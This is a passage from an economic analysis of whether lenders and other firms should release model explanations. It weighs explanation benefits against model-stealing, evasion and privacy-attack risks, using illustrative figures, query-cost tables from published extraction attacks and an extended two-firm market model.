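Someone who steals a model can profit even if the copy is worse than the original. Suppose a rival lender could spend £1 million building a model that would earn it £1.5 million, or £50,000 on a copy that would earn £1.2 million. The copy would leave a profit of £1.15 million, compared with £500,000 from building its own. The rival could also improve the copy with its own data, or combine what it learned from several competitors, and might then overtake them. A fraudster who wants a copy only to practise on doesn't need it to outperform the original.

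Raff and colleagues are right that the risk of legal action and the effort of keeping up belong in the thief's calculation. They suggest retraining models regularly to defend against evasion. This would also make stolen credit models out of date, and the thief would have to pay for a new copy each time.

### When is an explanation worth releasing?

No published study supplies the figures needed to apply this reasoning to explanations, so the following example is only an illustration with invented numbers. Let q₁ be the yearly probability of a successful attack if the lender releases an explanation, q₀ the probability if it doesn't, and L the loss from an attack. Releasing the explanation pays if its yearly benefit B satisfies

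$$B > (q_1 - q_0)\,L$$

The law already requires the lender to give some reasons, so the decision is whether to add exact Shapley values. Suppose these values would be worth £50,000 a year through fewer complaints and more applications, and a copied model would cost the lender £2 million.

| Added yearly probability of attack | Expected extra loss | Net benefit of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2,000 | £48,000 |
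| 1% | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| 2.5% | £50,000 | £0 |
| 5% | £100,000 | −£50,000 |
| 10% | £200,000 | −£150,000 |

Releasing exact Shapley values is justified only if the yearly probability of an attack is below 2.5%, and nobody knows whether a real lender's probability is above or below that. Suppose 1,000 similar lenders had each released exact values for a year and no attack had become public. If every attack became public, the lender could be 95% confident that the yearly probability was below 0.3%. If only one attack in five became public, the limit would be 1.5%, which is still low enough to justify releasing the values. If only one in a hundred did, the limit would be 30%, and the absence of public attacks would not help the lender decide.

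The lender could also release a rounded counterfactual instead. If that brought in £45,000 of the £50,000, the exact Shapley values would add only £5,000. They would be the better choice only if the probability of attack were less than a quarter of a percentage point higher with them than with the counterfactual.

### What an explanation saves the attacker

Attackers do a similar calculation. If a copy is worth V and each query costs k, an attack that always succeeds after N queries is worthwhile only if V exceeds kN plus any other costs. Allana and colleagues note that needing fewer queries especially helps attackers who pay for each one. The table shows how much money explanations would save attackers in two published attacks at three assumed prices. Milli and colleagues carried out the first attack, and Oksuz and colleagues give the figures for the second.

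| Model copied | Queries without explanations | Queries with gradients | Saved at 0.1 cents | Saved at 1 cent | Saved at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 10 | $0.99 | $9.90 | $990 |
| Small photographs, attacker has no data | 20 million | 2.5 million | $17,500 | $175,000 | $17.5 million |

Gradients cut the number of queries a hundredfold in the first attack and eightfold in the second, but they save far more money in the second. At a cent per query, explanations lower the second attack's cost from $200,000 to $25,000. This saving would change the attacker's decision if the copy were worth, say, $100,000, but not if it were worth $10,000 or $1 million. For the digit model, explanations matter only if the copy is worth between 10 cents and $10, which is too little to interest more than a few thieves.

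The risk of detection makes saving queries on large attacks more important. Suppose each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker who needs 2.5 million queries finishes about 8% of the time, and one who needs 20 million almost never does. An attacker who needs only 1,000 queries almost always finishes, with or without explanations.

A provider could try to remove the attacker's saving by charging more for explanations. If every query in the second attack came with an explanation, the provider would have to charge eight times the ordinary price. But Miura and colleagues' method uses the gradient in only one query in six. An attacker who could request explanations selectively would still save money until an explained reply cost 43 times as much as an ordinary one, which few honest customers would pay.

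The $175,000 saving also depends on a weak comparison. When Miura and colleagues ran the older attack, it reached 80.6% accuracy after 20 million queries, but its inventors had reported 88.1%. The attack with gradients passed 88.1% within 10 million queries, so it saved at least half the queries but not necessarily seven-eighths. On pictures of house numbers, Miura and colleagues found no difference between the two attacks.

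Attacks without explanations have since improved. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes a data-free attack that matched the accuracy of an earlier one, DisGUIDE, with 19.8% fewer queries on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% fewer on CIFAR-100. An economist who used the 20 million figure could therefore overstate how much explanations save an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues also warn against concluding from these experiments, which used large budgets, that every service that releases gradients is cheap to exploit.

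The price of queries hardly matters for some privacy attacks. When a thief has a stolen report, the explanation makes the attack more likely to succeed, not cheaper.

### Adding attacks to the two-firm market

In the preprint by Mohammadi and colleagues, each firm's profit is its revenue minus the cost of quality. An economist could subtract an expected loss that grows with the explanation level ξ:

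$$\pi_i = p_i d_i - \beta q_i^2 - R(\xi_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the price, dᵢ the firm's share of customers, qᵢ its quality, and R the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss. The effect depends on what kind of loss R represents. The following extensions are again illustrations. They use the earlier example of two lenders that have different explanation methods and whose customers choose mainly by explanation (t = £144, β = 1/144).

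Some losses don't depend on the number of customers, such as the cost of investigating a theft and replacing the model. If the regulator sets ξ, such a loss reduces profit but doesn't affect the price or quality that the firms choose. In the original model, total welfare rises by t/4, or £36 per customer, as ξ goes from 0 to 1. With two firms exposed to attack, more explanation helps only while

$$\frac{t}{4} > 2R'(\xi)$$

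where R′ is the rate at which the expected loss grows. Suppose R is aξ², so that the loss grows faster as explanations become more detailed.

| Expected loss per firm at full explanation, per customer (a) | Level at which more explanation starts to reduce welfare |
|---|---|
| £5 | Never |
| £12 | 0.75 |
| £24 | 0.375 |

Counting these attacks would strengthen Mohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that full explanation can do harm, and would not rely on their doubtful claim that firms would leave the market. It could also reverse their finding that mandatory explanations generally make society better off. If a is £24, requiring any level above 0.75 is worse than requiring no explanation, but if a is £5, the threat of attack changes little. The result therefore depends on the attack probability, which is unknown.

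Part of a firm's loss may be someone else's gain. If a new lender uses a stolen model to offer cheaper loans, its customers benefit. An economist who counted the victim's whole loss as a loss to society would then overstate the harm.

Fraud losses grow with the number of customers, so they affect prices differently. If fraud costs each lender an extra £2 per customer, both lenders raise their prices by £2. At ξ = 0.9, the price rises from £14.40 to £16.40, and each lender still makes £6.20 per customer in the market. The lenders can pass on the whole cost because the model assumes that every customer borrows from one of them. If some customers could do without a loan, the lenders would probably bear part of the cost.

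Copying can also change how much firms invest. Suppose that, after both lenders have paid for quality but before they set prices, there is a probability ρ that the one with the lower quality copies the other's model exactly. Both know this in advance, so each has less reason to improve. Solving the game with this change gives each firm a quality of

$$q = \frac{1-\rho}{12\beta}$$

If ρ is 50%, quality falls from 12 to 6 and the price stays the same. Each firm spends £0.25 on quality instead of £1, so its profit rises by £0.75. The average customer loses £3 of value. In this version, theft slightly benefits the firms because without it both would spend more on quality and neither would gain an advantage.

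In a market where customers choose mainly by quality, the weaker firm wouldn't want a perfect copy of its rival's model, even for free. Both firms make money because one offers better quality and the other a lower price, and a copy would start a price war. The threat would come from an outsider who publishes the model or uses it in another market. A single loss term can't represent all these cases, so the economist has to specify who is stealing the model and why.

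The answer also depends on the regulator's goal, which in the published version is consumer surplus. In the preprint's equations for this example, consumer surplus rises by 5t/4, or £180 per customer, as ξ goes from 0 to 1, mostly because prices fall. A regulator with that goal would ignore a fixed loss to the firms unless it drove one of them out of the market. It would still have a reason to limit explanations if fraud raised prices, copying reduced quality, or a leak harmed the customers.

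### Losses the firm doesn't bear

None of these versions automatically includes the harm to people whose records leak. Suppose a hospital gains £20,000 a year from releasing detailed explanations, which raise the yearly probability of a privacy attack by one percentage point. A successful attack would expose 10,000 former patients and harm them by an average of £300 each. The expected harm is £30,000 a year, more than the benefit. But if the hospital expects to pay only a tenth of that, £3,000, in fines and compensation, it will release the explanations. It would withhold them only if it expected to pay more than two-thirds of the harm.

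A firm can also release too little. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, she may benefit far more than the lender does. An economic model that added the harm to outsiders but left out this benefit would be biased towards secrecy.

| Attack | Who bears the loss first | Does the loss reach the firm's profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The firm, or customers if quality falls | Often, though theft can also reduce its spending on quality |
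| Evasion by a dishonest applicant | The lender, then honest customers through higher prices | Only the part it can't pass on |
| Membership inference | People in the training data | Only through fines, compensation or lost business |
| Working back from a stolen report | The applicant in the report | As above |
| Linkage through a real record | Another customer | As above |

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish the caller, the data subject and the adversary, but an economist would also have to identify who bears the loss. If a refused applicant recognises her neighbour in a counterfactual, the neighbour is harmed and the lender may lose nothing. Charging for explanations would discourage some people from requesting them, but the money would go to the lender, not the neighbour. A regulator who maximises consumer surplus would count the neighbour's loss only while she remained a customer.
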